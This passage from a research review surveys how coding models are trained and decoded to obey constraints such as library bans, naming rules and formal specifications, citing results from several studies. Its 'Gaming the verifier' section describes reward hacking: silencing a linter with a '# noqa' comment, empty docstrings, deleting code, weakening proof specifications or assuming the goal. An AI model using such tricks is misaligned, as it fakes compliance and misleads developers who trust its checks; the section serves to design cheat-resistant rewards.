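The task and tests can come from an existing collection of coding problems, but the constraints take more work. One approach is to add them to a finished task. In *MulDimIF*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o add one or two constraints at a time to ordinary questions and discard any combination that conflicted. Their constraints concern the length, format, language and content of general text. Six annotators spent four weeks checking the 9,106 resulting examples and the Python code that verifies them.

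Another approach is to derive constraints from an existing answer. If an answer has four paragraphs and a polite tone, both can be added to the question as constraints. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 30,000 examples this way in *RECAST*, and Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) built about 22,000 in *VERIF*. Both datasets also consist of general instructions, although RECAST's source material includes some coding tasks.

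Constraints taken from one answer rarely contradict each other, because that answer satisfies them all. But if models wrote the source programs, the data would contain few of the constraints that models most need to practise, those that go against their defaults. For example, the line-counting program from the start of this report would yield the constraint "use os for file paths", which the model already obeys by habit.

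Developers can produce the answers by having a model write several programs for each task, running the tests and checks, and keeping the programs that pass. RECAST instead had several models answer each instruction and then vote on the best answer.

### Three ways to train on it

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only on the compliant answers. For example, the training data includes a line counter that uses `pathlib`, but not the usual `os.listdir` version marked as wrong.

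Preference training shows the model pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does this without a separate model to score the answers.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need stored answers, because the model learns from the verifier's scores for its own programs. The reinforcement learning experiments below all use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers the same prompt several times. The algorithm then compares each answer's reward with the others:

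advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### A reward for tests and constraints

The simplest reward is all-or-nothing. A program gets 1 if it passes its tests and satisfies every constraint, and 0 otherwise. A fractional reward gives credit for partial compliance:

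reward = T + c / n

T is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, c is the number of constraints it satisfies, and n is the number of constraints. Suppose a model writes three versions of the line counter:

| Version | Tests | Constraints satisfied | All-or-nothing reward | Fractional reward | Advantage from the fractional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 4 of 5 | 0 | 1.8 | +1.22 |
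| B | Pass | 2 of 5 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| C | Fail | 5 of 5 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.22 |

The all-or-nothing reward gives every version the same score, so the model learns nothing. The fractional reward ranks A above B and B above C, which pushes the model towards programs that work and satisfy most of their constraints.

This fractional reward still gives a broken program that satisfies every constraint 1.0, the same as a working program that satisfies none. Giving the tests any weight above 1 would fix this. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, applied the same principle when they trained agents to repair bugs and write tests. A correct repair earned 3.0 points, and the other parts of the reward could together change the total by at most 2.6, so a correct repair always scored higher than an incorrect one.

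GRPO also limits what a fractional reward can teach. If all three versions use snake_case, that constraint adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out. If none of them uses pathlib, that constraint cancels out too, so the model doesn't learn to use it. Supervised fine-tuning can still teach such a constraint, because its examples can include programs that the model would never have written by itself. Developers can therefore fine-tune first, until the model complies at least occasionally, and then switch to reinforcement learning.

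### Fine-tuning on 6,500 coding instructions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested supervised fine-tuning on code in *CodeIF-Bench*. Their benchmark consists of Python tasks with added instructions modelled on code review comments. The fine-tuning test used its 70 self-contained tasks, which have 427 instructions of seven types. Three types concern how the code is written (its comments, complexity and style). The other four concern behavior, such as which error to raise, so the scores only partly measure compliance with constraints.

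DeepSeek-V3 turned about 800 tasks from outside the benchmark into roughly 6,500 training examples. Two models were then trained on these examples, using only two consumer graphics cards, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Each cell gives pass@1 before and after fine-tuning, in percent. When a task includes an instruction, the program has to pass both the task's tests and the test for the instruction, so a model can't raise its score by obeying the instruction but breaking the program.

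| Model | Task alone | Instruction in the first prompt | Same instruction in a second turn | New instructions over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 38.6 / 39.8 | 35.4 / 38.7 | 29.3 / 32.6 | 18.1 / 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 45.7 / 52.8 | 38.2 / 43.4 | 36.9 / 35.4 | 19.3 / 19.0 |

(The paper prints DeepSeek's gain with the instruction in the first prompt as 0.5 points, but its scores differ by 3.3.)

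Qwen seems to have become a better programmer without becoming any better at following instructions. After training, its score rose by 5.2 points on tasks with an added instruction and by 7.1 on the plain tasks, so its score with an instruction went from 84% of its score without one to 82%. For DeepSeek, the same ratio rose from 92% to 97%, which is more encouraging, though a difference of a few points on 70 tasks could easily be chance. A control model trained on the same tasks without added instructions would have helped to separate gains in programming from gains in instruction following.

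Neither model improved on tasks where new instructions arrived over several turns. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained only single-turn examples. The experiment was small by current standards and both models are old, so the result is weak evidence of what a larger training run could achieve.

### Preference training for correctness and quality

In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) trained five models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of accepted and rejected programs. They used DPO and BoNBoN, a method that learns from the best and worst of several answers. They made one set of pairs for functional goals, such as correct code, and another for non-functional goals, such as readability. Their quality benchmark, CODAL, scores five properties, only one of which is instruction following.

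The experiments started either from a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, or from a version that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions, which is closer to what people use. Preference training improved the tuned versions in 51% of the functional comparisons and 53% of the non-functional ones. The average relative gain was 4.9% for functional goals and 10.6% for non-functional ones.

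Pretrained models improved much more. CodeLlama-7B's non-functional score rose by 75%, and Llama-3-8B's functional score rose by 42%. Even so, they generally scored lower than the versions that developers had already tuned.

Sivapiran and Uddin recommend putting non-functional goals first because training for functional goals was riskier, lowering CodeLlama-7B's functional score by 40%. But each goal had its own training data, so this loss and the model's 75% non-functional gain appear to come from different training runs. The results show that the non-functional goal was easier to train for, but not whether training for readable code made CodeLlama's programs less likely to work.

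Each model went through supervised fine-tuning on the accepted programs before the preference stage. Models whose scores fell during fine-tuning usually ended up worse, so developers could save a good deal of computing by testing the model before the preference stage.

### Rewarding the share of a proof

The clearest comparison between an all-or-nothing and a fractional reward comes from formally verified code. A formal specification, which CodeNOVA also used, describes a program in logic and is a special kind of constraint. The verifier splits the specification into separate claims it has to prove, called proof obligations.

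Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, gave models a specification and had them write the program, along with the annotations the verifier needs for its proof. During training, the models had up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read its messages and revise. They had to return the specification unchanged, whereas CodeNOVA's models wrote their own.

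The fractional reward sorts obligations into categories and calculates a weighted average:

Ω = Σ w r / Σ w

Here r is the share of a category's obligations that the program meets, and w is the category's weight. When the model writes both the code and the proof, postconditions, which must hold when the program finishes, have a weight of 1, and preconditions, which must hold when one function calls another, have a weight of 0.5. If a specification has four postconditions and two preconditions, a program that fails only one postcondition scores (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or 0.83. It would score 0 under an all-or-nothing reward. A complete proof earns 2 extra points, so it scores much higher than a nearly complete one.

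The table gives the share of unseen DafnyBench problems for which the trained model produced a complete proof. DafnyBench contains programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. In the easier task, the model received a correct program and only had to write the annotations.

| Training | Code and proof (%) | Annotations only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on finished proofs | 53.2 | 60.9 |
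| All-or-nothing reward | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Fractional reward | 93.5 | 76.7 |

The runs with the two rewards used the same number of training steps, the same settings, and a helper model that could rewrite the annotations. Without the helper, the fractional reward still reached 88.7%.

Ma and colleagues explain the advantage of partial credit the same way as in the line-counting example. When every attempt fails, an all-or-nothing reward gives the model nothing to learn from. This probably accounts for part of the gap, but the untrained model succeeded about two thirds of the time on both tasks, so it's hard to see why partial credit would add 22.5 points on one and 1.5 on the other.

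Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse. The training examples showed finished proofs in a single turn, while the test gave the model 20 turns to respond to error messages, so the model may have learned the wrong way of working. Fine-tuning a coding agent on finished, compliant programs could cause the same problem.

The large gain also occurred in only one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Four smaller models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, improved by only 8 to 13 points on code and proof combined.

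On SWE-Proof, whose specifications are based on changes to real Python projects, the large model's score rose from 56.3% to 100%. The 100% may be inflated, because Ma and colleagues report the checkpoint from each run that did best on the test problems, which favors lucky results. Each evaluation may also have covered only 32 problems, since their SWE-Proof scores for this task and for annotations alone are all multiples of 1/32.

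In a further experiment, the model had to produce a working change to the project as well as the proof. With the helper model, training raised the share of changes that passed the project's hidden tests from 59.6% to 72.5%, though the model was also rewarded directly for passing those tests.

### Evidence from general instructions

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to follow constraints in general text. These experiments don't test whether models obey constraints in code, but MulDimIF measured how such training affects a model's coding.

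Ye and colleagues trained on 7,906 of their examples and rewarded each answer for the number of constraints it satisfied. Under GRPO, this is equivalent to rewarding the share satisfied, because all the answers in a group have the same constraints. Each cell gives the scores before and after training, in percent. The IFEval column is an all-constraints rate on a separate benchmark. "Direct" means the model answered without first reasoning at length.

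| Model | MulDimIF test | IFEval | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.2 / 88.1 | 70.8 / 79.1 | 70.7 / 70.1 | 69.7 / 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.7 / 82.1 | 61.6 / 79.3 | 77.4 / 84.2 | 73.9 / 80.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 56.2 / 86.9 | 82.4 / 86.7 | 85.4 / 87.8 | 89.1 / 79.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 61.0 / 83.7 | 84.1 / 87.4 | 72.6 / 80.5 | 82.5 / 78.6 |
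| Qwen3-14B, direct | 60.0 / 86.4 | 86.1 / 87.1 | 91.5 / 89.6 | 83.7 / 82.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 64.4 / 85.8 | 86.9 / 86.9 | 76.2 / 79.3 | 88.7 / 93.4 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the training didn't harm general performance. That is roughly true on average, since HumanEval scores rose by about 3 points and MBPP scores fell by about 1. But MBPP scores fell in four of the six cases, and Qwen3-8B in direct mode lost 10 points, or 26 of 257 problems. The same model gained 2.4 points on HumanEval, so a developer who checked only HumanEval would have missed the loss.

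Peng and colleagues used Python code to check length, format and keywords, and a judging model to check everything else, such as style. The reward was the average of two all-or-nothing scores, one for each group of constraints. After training, the all-constraints rate on IFEval rose from 68.4% to 84.5% for TULU 3 SFT, and from 59.9% to 75.6% for a small reasoning model. Seven tests of general ability showed little or no harm, but none of them was a coding benchmark.

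The judging model needed eight high-end graphics processors, and scoring the answers took about 80% of each training step. With a much smaller judge that ran on one processor, the IFEval score was 80.0% instead of 84.5%. Developers who train on coding constraints can avoid much of this computation where a linter can check the answers.

RECAST has longer lists of constraints and much lower scores. Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned two models and then trained them with a reward equal to the share of constraints satisfied. These are the all-constraints rates, averaged over four levels of difficulty:

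| Model | Fine-tuned on the source data (%) | Fine-tuned on RECAST data (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 | 9.6 | 10.1 |

The paper's own averages for the two RECAST stages are higher, about 31% to 32%, because they mix the all-constraints rate with separate rates for rule-checked and judged constraints. Both stages helped, but the models still broke at least one constraint in about nine out of ten answers. Guo and colleagues tested general ability with science questions and reasoning puzzles. Scores fell after fine-tuning on the RECAST data and recovered with reinforcement learning.

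They also tried a repair loop on ready-made versions of the same two models, scoring only the constraints that fixed rules can check. With the loop, the share of answers that satisfied all such constraints fell from 11.4% to 7.0% for one model and from 10.6% to 6.5% for the other, so the loop seems to have made them worse. Small models given long lists of constraints may break one while fixing another.

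### Constraints that were not in the training data

A company can't train a model on every constraint it will ever write, so training is much more useful if it carries over to new ones.

In general text, improvement from training on constraints partly carries over to constraints outside the training data. The VERIF data contained five kinds of constraint, and the trained model also improved on most of the other kinds in IFEval. In MulDimIF, scores rose by an average of 34 points on test questions built the same way as the training data, but only 6 points on IFEval. Part of that difference is a ceiling effect, since several models already scored above 80% on IFEval. The rest suggests that much of the larger gain was specific to MulDimIF's constraints.

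The proof-writing model improved on all three sets of problems that Ma and colleagues kept out of training. Its success rate rose from 67.9% to 92.4% on new Dafny problems and from 17.2% to 36.6% on problems in Rust, which was absent from the training data. What the model learned about working with a verifier apparently helped in Rust too, although it still failed on most of those problems.

Results for conversations are less consistent. VERIF and MulDimIF trained on single-turn examples, yet most of their models also improved on multi-turn conversations. TULU 3 SFT's score on the third turn rose from 40.3% to 54.0%. CodeIF-Bench also trained its models on single turns, but they showed no such gain. Gains from reinforcement learning may carry over to conversations better than gains from supervised fine-tuning, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

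A direct test for code would train a model on some kinds of constraint and score it on others. Zhong and colleagues' 30 Python checks could supply both the rewards and the final scores, for example with 20 checks used for training and 10 held back. The held-back group should include constraints that go against the model's default coding style, because a model can satisfy a new naming rule just because it already names things that way.

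### Whether training closes the gap

All of these experiments report scores for outputs, but not whether the models could restate their constraints before and after training. A gain could therefore come from reading constraints more carefully or from obeying constraints the model could already restate.

Two findings hint at the second explanation. Before training their models, Peng and colleagues had them answer each IFEval prompt 64 times. The share of prompts with at least one fully compliant answer was more than 20 points higher than the share answered correctly on a single try. The models could often produce a compliant answer but usually didn't, and training made such answers more likely. With 64 tries, however, some successes must have been luck.

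Ye and colleagues found that training changed the attention modules most. These modules determine how much each word in the prompt affects the answer. In a few examples, the words that stated a constraint had more influence on the output after training. This would be expected if the models had read the constraints all along and given them too little weight. But a few examples can't establish that, and better understanding of the constraints could also have increased their influence.

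Researchers could answer the question more directly by running Kruthof's restatement probe once before training and once after.

### Gaming the verifier

A model in training tries to earn a reward, and the verifier decides what earns it. If there is an easier way to satisfy the verifier than to satisfy the constraint, training may teach the model that instead. Suppose a linter rule bans the `os` module. The model could write:

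```python
import os  # noqa
```

The comment makes many Python linters ignore the line, so the code appears to obey the ban. A model could also meet a docstring requirement with a meaningless docstring, or delete the code that causes a violation, as some agents did in *Fixed or Deleted?*. Functional tests would catch many deletions but not the comment or the meaningless docstring. Verifier errors also do more damage in training than in a repair loop, because a false alarm that the model learns from can affect every program it writes afterwards.

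Proof verifiers have similar loopholes. A model can weaken the specification until it is easy to prove, or add a statement that tells the verifier to assume what the model was supposed to prove. Ma and colleagues therefore ran an audit on every submission. It compared the specification with the original and searched for statements that skip a proof. They set the rewards so that cheating never paid:

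| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

They also counted the obligations before the model started, so it couldn't raise the share it proved by adding trivial claims. When the model only had to write annotations, they checked further claims, which they took from a reference proof and never showed to the model.

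The same precautions would work for coding constraints. A developer could set the list of constraints in advance, remove any comments that switch off the linter before scoring a program, and score any attempt to bypass a check lower than an undisguised violation.

Judging models may be easier to fool than fixed rules. In one VERIF experiment, a judging model checked every constraint, including those that code could have checked. The reward rose more steeply during training than with code checks alone, but the finished model scored 81.7% on IFEval, compared with 84.5% for code and judge combined. Peng and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been easier to exploit, but they didn't test this. Training with the judge alone still worked better than training with code checks alone, which reached 74.7% because the checks didn't cover most of the constraints in the data.

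A verifier that the model writes itself is even riskier, because a test can share the mistake in the code it checks. When Mohsin and colleagues had agents write tests for bug repairs, only 26.8% of the repairs that passed the tests were correct. They then trained the agents with a reward for tests that caught faulty repairs, and the figure rose to 41.7%. More than half of the accepted repairs were still wrong, so developers who let a model write constraint checks should try those checks on programs with known violations before using them as a reward.

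## What constraints cost in working code

Code that keeps every constraint is useless if it gives wrong answers. Adding constraints to a task can lower pass@1, and a remedy that gets the model to keep more of them can lower it further or recover some of the loss. Suppose a model solves 50% of its tasks without constraints, 47% with five constraints in the prompt, and 45% when the user also adds a remedy. The constraints lowered pass@1 by three points and the remedy lowered it by two more, but someone who compared only the first and last figures would attribute the whole five-point drop to the remedy.

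The experiments below score only the code, so they can't show whether the models could have restated the constraints they broke.

### Five constraints on short Python problems

Zhong and colleagues measured how adding constraints affects whether models' code works, using two existing sets of Python problems. BigCodeBench has 1,140 practical programming tasks, and LiveCodeBench has 1,055 problems from programming contests. The researchers added five of their 30 constraints to each problem. Claude 4 Opus picked the five for each problem by going through the list in random order and keeping each constraint that was relevant to the problem and compatible with those already picked. Two of the researchers reviewed 500 of these choices and agreed with all of them.

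The test covered 31 models on BigCodeBench but only 24 on LiveCodeBench, because the other seven too often failed to return a complete answer there. In the single-turn setting, the prompt contains the problem and all five constraints. In the multi-turn setting, the model first solves the plain problem, then receives one constraint per turn and rewrites its program each time, and only the last version counts. In both settings, the model has standing instructions to satisfy every instruction in the conversation and keep the program working.

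These averages follow from the results for each model:

| | BigCodeBench, single-turn | BigCodeBench, multi-turn | LiveCodeBench, single-turn | LiveCodeBench, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 without constraints (%) | 47.9 | 47.9 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| Pass@1 with five constraints (%) | 45.2 | 43.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 |
| Functional regression (%) | 5.76 | 9.31 | 6.93 | 8.84 |
| All-constraints rate (%) | 23.5 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 23.6 |

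Adding the constraints lowered pass@1 on BigCodeBench by 2.8 points. Presenting them one at a time lowered it by another 1.7 points but raised the rate at which models met all the constraints by 4.5 points. Lin and colleagues found a similar trade-off in older models when they asked for more readable code in a second step. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model given all the constraints at once tends to prioritize correctness, while a series of edits lets it handle each constraint separately. Models followed the first constraint most reliably in a single turn and the last one most reliably over several turns, perhaps because later edits undo some of the earlier ones.

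(The paper's introduction gives single-turn regressions of 5.85% and 6.61%, which don't match the table. Both versions are correct. The introduction averages the 31 or 24 separate regressions, while the table shows the regression in average pass@1, as the paper's results section does for BigCodeBench.)

Even the best models satisfied all five constraints in about half the tasks at most. In a single turn, the highest scores were 46.75% on BigCodeBench, by Claude 4 Opus, and 40.95% on LiveCodeBench, by GPT-5. Over several turns, GPT-5 scored highest on both, with 48.51% and 50.14%. The newest of these models are from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

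A user wants a program that works and follows the constraints, but the paper scores the two separately. With five constraints in a single turn, about 52% of Claude 4 Opus's programs for BigCodeBench passed their tests and about 47% satisfied every constraint. If the two outcomes were independent, about 24% of the programs would have done both.

### Exceptions and doubts

The introduction also says that pass@1 falls for all models, but the detailed results contain exceptions. In single-turn use on BigCodeBench, Claude 4 Opus solved slightly more tasks with constraints than without, whether it had one constraint or five. With five, its regression was −2.08%, which means about 12 more tasks solved out of 1,140. This may not be a real improvement, because all five comparisons use the same run without constraints, and bad luck in that run would make all five look like gains. Claude's reasoning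 mode also required a higher randomness setting than most of the other models used.

On LiveCodeBench, Claude 4 Opus went against the average pattern, regressing 8.96% in a single turn but only 2.34% over several. In all, 9 models regressed less over several turns on that benchmark, compared with 4 of the 31 on BigCodeBench. So adding constraints one at a time doesn't always break more programs, and a developer would have to test the particular model they plan to use.

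The choice of constraints probably makes the drop in working code look larger than it would be for an everyday list. The researchers left out any constraint that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time with no loss of pass@1, so the set leans towards constraints that models break or that damage their code.

Some of the lost programs may also have been correct. The notes for the pathlib constraint warn about tests that replace Python's `open` function with a stand-in so they can run without a real file. Code that opens the file through pathlib bypasses the stand-in, finds no file and fails, although it would work on a real folder. Constraints on libraries were only 2.2% of those in the BigCodeBench set, so this can't explain much of the average. But the line counter could fail its tests for this reason even after a correct repair.

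Whether the trade is worth making depends on what users care about. Zhong and colleagues compared their scores with ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A weighted mix of pass@1 and compliance matched the coding ratings better than either score alone. Compliance alone matched the voters' ranking better than pass@1 alone for BigCodeBench, but pass@1 did better for LiveCodeBench. This evidence is fairly weak because the researchers picked the best weight using the same ratings, so the mix could hardly have done worse than either score alone, and because models that follow constraints well may please voters for other reasons.

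### Structural constraints on a whole server

The loss of working code can be much greater when a constraint shapes an entire application. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had coding agents build the server for a website where users post articles and comments. Every agent worked from the same API contract, which defines the server's 19 operations and the exact form of each request and response. The tests sent 32 requests to the running server and checked 291 assertions about its replies. They did not inspect the code, so an agent could organise its program in any way and still pass.

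Each task named one of eight web frameworks, four for Python and four for JavaScript. The researchers then added up to three more constraints:

- The code must follow Clean Architecture, a layered design with separate directories for handling requests, applying the site's rules, defining the data and reading or writing it.
- The server must store its data in a particular database, either PostgreSQL or SQLite.
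- The code must reach the database through an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that lets a program handle database records as ordinary objects instead of writing queries in SQL.

The combinations gave 80 tasks, each run three times. Separate verifiers checked the structure, and any run that broke a structural constraint scored zero.

Eight combinations of model and agent passed more than half of the assertions when only the framework was fixed, with an average score of 78%. Their average fell to 67% with one further constraint, 53% with two and 49% with all three. Very little of this 30-point fall comes from the rule that a violation scores zero, since the fall is still 28 points without it.

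Some models did not decline steadily. MiniMax-M2.5 did slightly better with one further constraint than with none, and GPT-5.2 rose from 27% with two to 48% with three. To save money, the researchers gave these models only 16 of the tasks, which comes to 12 runs at each level, so chance could explain some of the variation. They also suggest that naming an ORM helped GPT-5.2 by making it clearer how the program should access its data.

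The loss also depended on the agent software. GPT-5-mini lost 28 points in Mini-SWE-Agent, which works only through terminal commands, but 14 in OpenHands, which has dedicated tools for editing and searching code. Qwen3-Coder-Next lost slightly more in OpenHands than in Mini-SWE-Agent.

To separate the constraints, Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in only one of them.

| Added constraint | Average change in assertions passed (points) | Standard error |
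|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | −19.3 | 2.5 |
| SQLite | −14.3 | 2.5 |
| Clean Architecture | −9.1 | 1.6 |
| SQLAlchemy (ORM for Python) | −1.5 | 2.1 |
| Sequelize (ORM for JavaScript) | −0.6 | 2.2 |

The large database effect may overstate how much obeying a constraint hurts an agent's ability to write working code. An agent with no database constraint could presumably keep everything in memory, so requiring a database may have made the program bigger. The ORM constraint is more like the pathlib constraint, because it replaces one way of doing a job with another. The ORM effect was too small to tell apart from zero.

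### Programs that comply and don't work

Dente and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify 222 failed runs from two models by cause, using the end of each run, the test results and the server's logs. One of the researchers labelled 50 of the errors without seeing GPT-5.2's answers and agreed with it on 49. In about 71% of the failed runs, the server started and offered the right addresses but behaved incorrectly. Data-layer errors made up about 45% of these logic errors, or a little under a third of all the failures. Some were database queries that ran but returned the wrong records, and others were crashes from misuse of the ORM.

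The tiny drop in working code from requiring an ORM doesn't contradict this, because it is measured against a program that already uses a database through raw SQL, where the agent can make just as many mistakes in its queries.

Only about 1% of the failed runs were classified as constraint violations. Most of these servers had the structure that the prompt demanded but returned wrong answers, unlike the line counter, which works but breaks a constraint.

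The framework made a large difference too. Averaged over three models in both agents, code passed about 50% of assertions in Express, Koa and Flask, but only about 25% in Django and FastAPI. The first three leave most things for the programmer to write out, while Django and FastAPI do more through built-in conventions that the code must fit. A single convention can cause many errors. Fastify's default of rejecting a common type of request when it has no content caused half of MiniMax-M2.5's logic errors. Requiring a certain framework can therefore bring in rules that aren't stated in the prompt.

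In a further test, agents had to restore missing features in projects that already used a layered architecture, PostgreSQL and an ORM. Only GPT-5.2 solved at least half of the 20 tasks. The test didn't include versions of these projects without the constraints, so the result shows that such work is hard but not how much of the difficulty comes from the constraints.

The paper proposes giving agents framework documentation, having them plan around the constraints, or training them on code with many conventions. It didn't test any of these, so its figures show how much working code is lost under constraints, but not how much a remedy would increase or reduce that loss.

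### Blocking tokens as the model writes

Some software enforces constraints during generation, so that the model can't write certain violations in the first place. A model writes code one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. In constrained decoding, a checker rules out the tokens that can't lead to a permitted program. The software sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the others:

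new probability = old probability / total probability of the permitted tokens

The studies of this method use open models because the software needs access to token probabilities. The rules they test mostly concern whether code is valid, for example whether it calls functions that exist. So the studies are only indirect evidence about naming rules or library bans, though a developer could block a banned library in the same way.

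Blocking can produce code that satisfies the rule and does the wrong thing. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The program needs the rank of a matrix. Older versions of PyTorch offer `torch.matrix_rank` for this, but the installed version has only `torch.linalg.matrix_rank`. The model has already written `torch.` and has to complete the name.

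| Completion | Available in this version | Probability without blocking (%) | Probability with blocking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` | No | 57.44 | 0 |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` | Yes | 19.21 | 20.12 |
| `matrix_power` | Yes | 0.20 | 57.70 |

`matrix_power` multiplies a matrix by itself, which has nothing to do with its rank. Without blocking, the model was about 96 times as likely to choose the correct available function as `matrix_power`. With blocking, it was almost three times as likely to choose `matrix_power` as the correct function.

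This happens because the checker works one token at a time. The first token, `matrix`, has a probability of 60.46%, and the checker permits it because some available functions begin that way. After the underscore that follows, `rank` has a probability of 99.59%, but the checker blocks it because `matrix_rank` doesn't exist. The model can't go back and start with `linalg`, so nearly all of the probability moves to `power`, the best remaining continuation of `matrix_`.

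When a likely continuation turns out to be forbidden, AdapTrack recalculates the probabilities of the earlier tokens and may go back to change them. In the example, the probability of starting with `matrix` drops from 60.46% to 0.55%. The software then keeps that start with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise picks a different one. Li and colleagues prove that this restores the right proportions among the completions explored so far, so the available function that the model originally rated highest becomes the most likely choice again.

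In a test of 1,000 real files that call older functions of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B completed the call correctly 21.7% of the time without blocking, 35.6% with ordinary blocking and 49.3% with AdapTrack. Ordinary blocking helped here because a call to a function that doesn't exist always fails.

Blocking helped less on general coding problems. Li and colleagues ran four models on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, with a checker that blocked type errors, such as using text where the program needs a number. Ordinary blocking lowered pass@1 in five of the eight comparisons, by up to 4.6 points. AdapTrack beat ordinary blocking in all eight but did worse than no blocking in two, which Li and colleagues attribute to limits of the checker.

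### Incomplete rules

A checker is incomplete if it rejects some valid programs. Backtracking can't fix this, because the checker will reject those programs however the software arrives at them.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested an incomplete checker for TypeScript, which covers most of the language but not, for example, calls to functions defined later in the program. Six models attempted HumanEval problems with and without blocking, and two of them also attempted MBPP problems. The pass rate was higher without blocking in all 24 comparisons, and statistically significantly so in 22. At the lowest randomness setting, blocking lowered the pass rate by between 2.8 and 10 percentage points. Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, fell from 82.3% to 72.3% on HumanEval.

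In one problem, the program has to count even and odd palindromes. Without blocking, Gemma-2-2B called a helper named `isPalindrome` and defined it later in the program, which TypeScript allows. With blocking, the checker rejected the name because the helper didn't exist yet. The model had already written `is`, so it continued with `isNaN`, a built-in function that checks whether a value is not a number. It then wrote a helper called `isN` and never used it. The program had no type errors but gave wrong answers.

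Other blocked programs never finished, because the model repeated the same text until it reached the time or length limit. This almost never happened without blocking.

Biagiola and colleagues measured how often the checker was at fault by running it on 4,231 programs that Gemma-2-2B had written without blocking and that TypeScript's own compiler accepted. The checker rejected 982 of them, or 23%. A false rejection during decoding changes what the model writes next, whereas in a repair loop it comes after the program is complete, and a person can overrule it.

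Li and colleagues found smaller losses from blocking type errors, perhaps partly because they had fixed several bugs in their checker and restarted generation when it got stuck.

Biagiola and colleagues tested two remedies. One was to train the model with GRPO to write programs that the incomplete checker accepts, giving a reward of 1 for an accepted program and 0 for any other. This raised Qwen2.5-32B's HumanEval pass rate with blocking by 5.3 points, to about 77%, still about 5 points below its rate without blocking. For Gemma-2-2B the gap closed entirely, but only because the pass rate without blocking fell by 3.7 points, to the level the model already had with blocking. The reward didn't depend on whether a program worked, so the model could earn it with programs like the `isNaN` one. The training problems also came from the benchmarks used for the final scores, which may have inflated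 the results.

The other remedy was to make the rules complete. This is hard for TypeScript, so the researchers switched to TOML, a simple configuration format, and used a checker that accepts everything the format allows. Blocking now improved functional correctness, by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. When they removed features from the checker, correctness fell by as much as 97% compared with the complete checker. A small gap in the rules may do little harm if models rarely need the missing feature, but a developer should run the checker on a good sample of working code before letting it block anything.

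*TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) applies both style and syntax rules during decoding. It treats possible continuations as branches of a tree, abandons a branch when it breaks a rule, and can explore several others at once. It can also run the code as one of its checks. The paper reports higher accuracy for small open models on Python, SQL and Rust tasks. Running the code can weed out programs that crash, so the gain doesn't show that style rules alone leave accuracy unharmed.

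### Functional cost by remedy

The figures for the four main remedies are much less complete. MultiCodeIF reported gains from repair but ran no functional tests. After constraint training, some coding scores rose and others fell, and the ISO-based prompts changed pass@1 by less than 3 points. The table covers only the studies in this section and marks the remedies for which they give no figure. A minus sign means fewer working programs.

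| Remedy | Compared with | Change in working code | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding five constraints one at a time | All five in one prompt | −1.7 points on BigCodeBench, −1.0 on LiveCodeBench | Zhong and colleagues |
| Blocking tokens, incomplete rules | No blocking | −2.8 to −10.0 points at low randomness | Biagiola and colleagues |
| Blocking tokens, type rules | No blocking | −4.6 to +2.5 points, apart from one gain of 23.6 | Li and colleagues |
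| Blocking tokens and going back | Ordinary blocking | +0.6 to +5.0 points | Li and colleagues |
| Training the model to fit incomplete rules | Blocking before the training | About 0 to +6 points | Biagiola and colleagues |
| Blocking tokens, complete rules (TOML) | No blocking | +2.5% for a large model, up to +54% for a small one | Biagiola and colleagues |
| Constraint checklist | – | No figure | – |
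| Breaking requirements down before coding | – | No figure | – |
| Repair loop with a verifier | – | No figure | – |
| Training on coding constraints such as naming rules or library bans | – | No figure | – |

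## Which constraints keep being broken

A constraint is resistant to remedies only if models keep breaking it after someone has tried one. Frequent violations in first drafts aren't enough to show resistance. A model told to use pathlib might write `os.listdir` in most of its line-counting scripts but switch to pathlib whenever a linter reports the violation.

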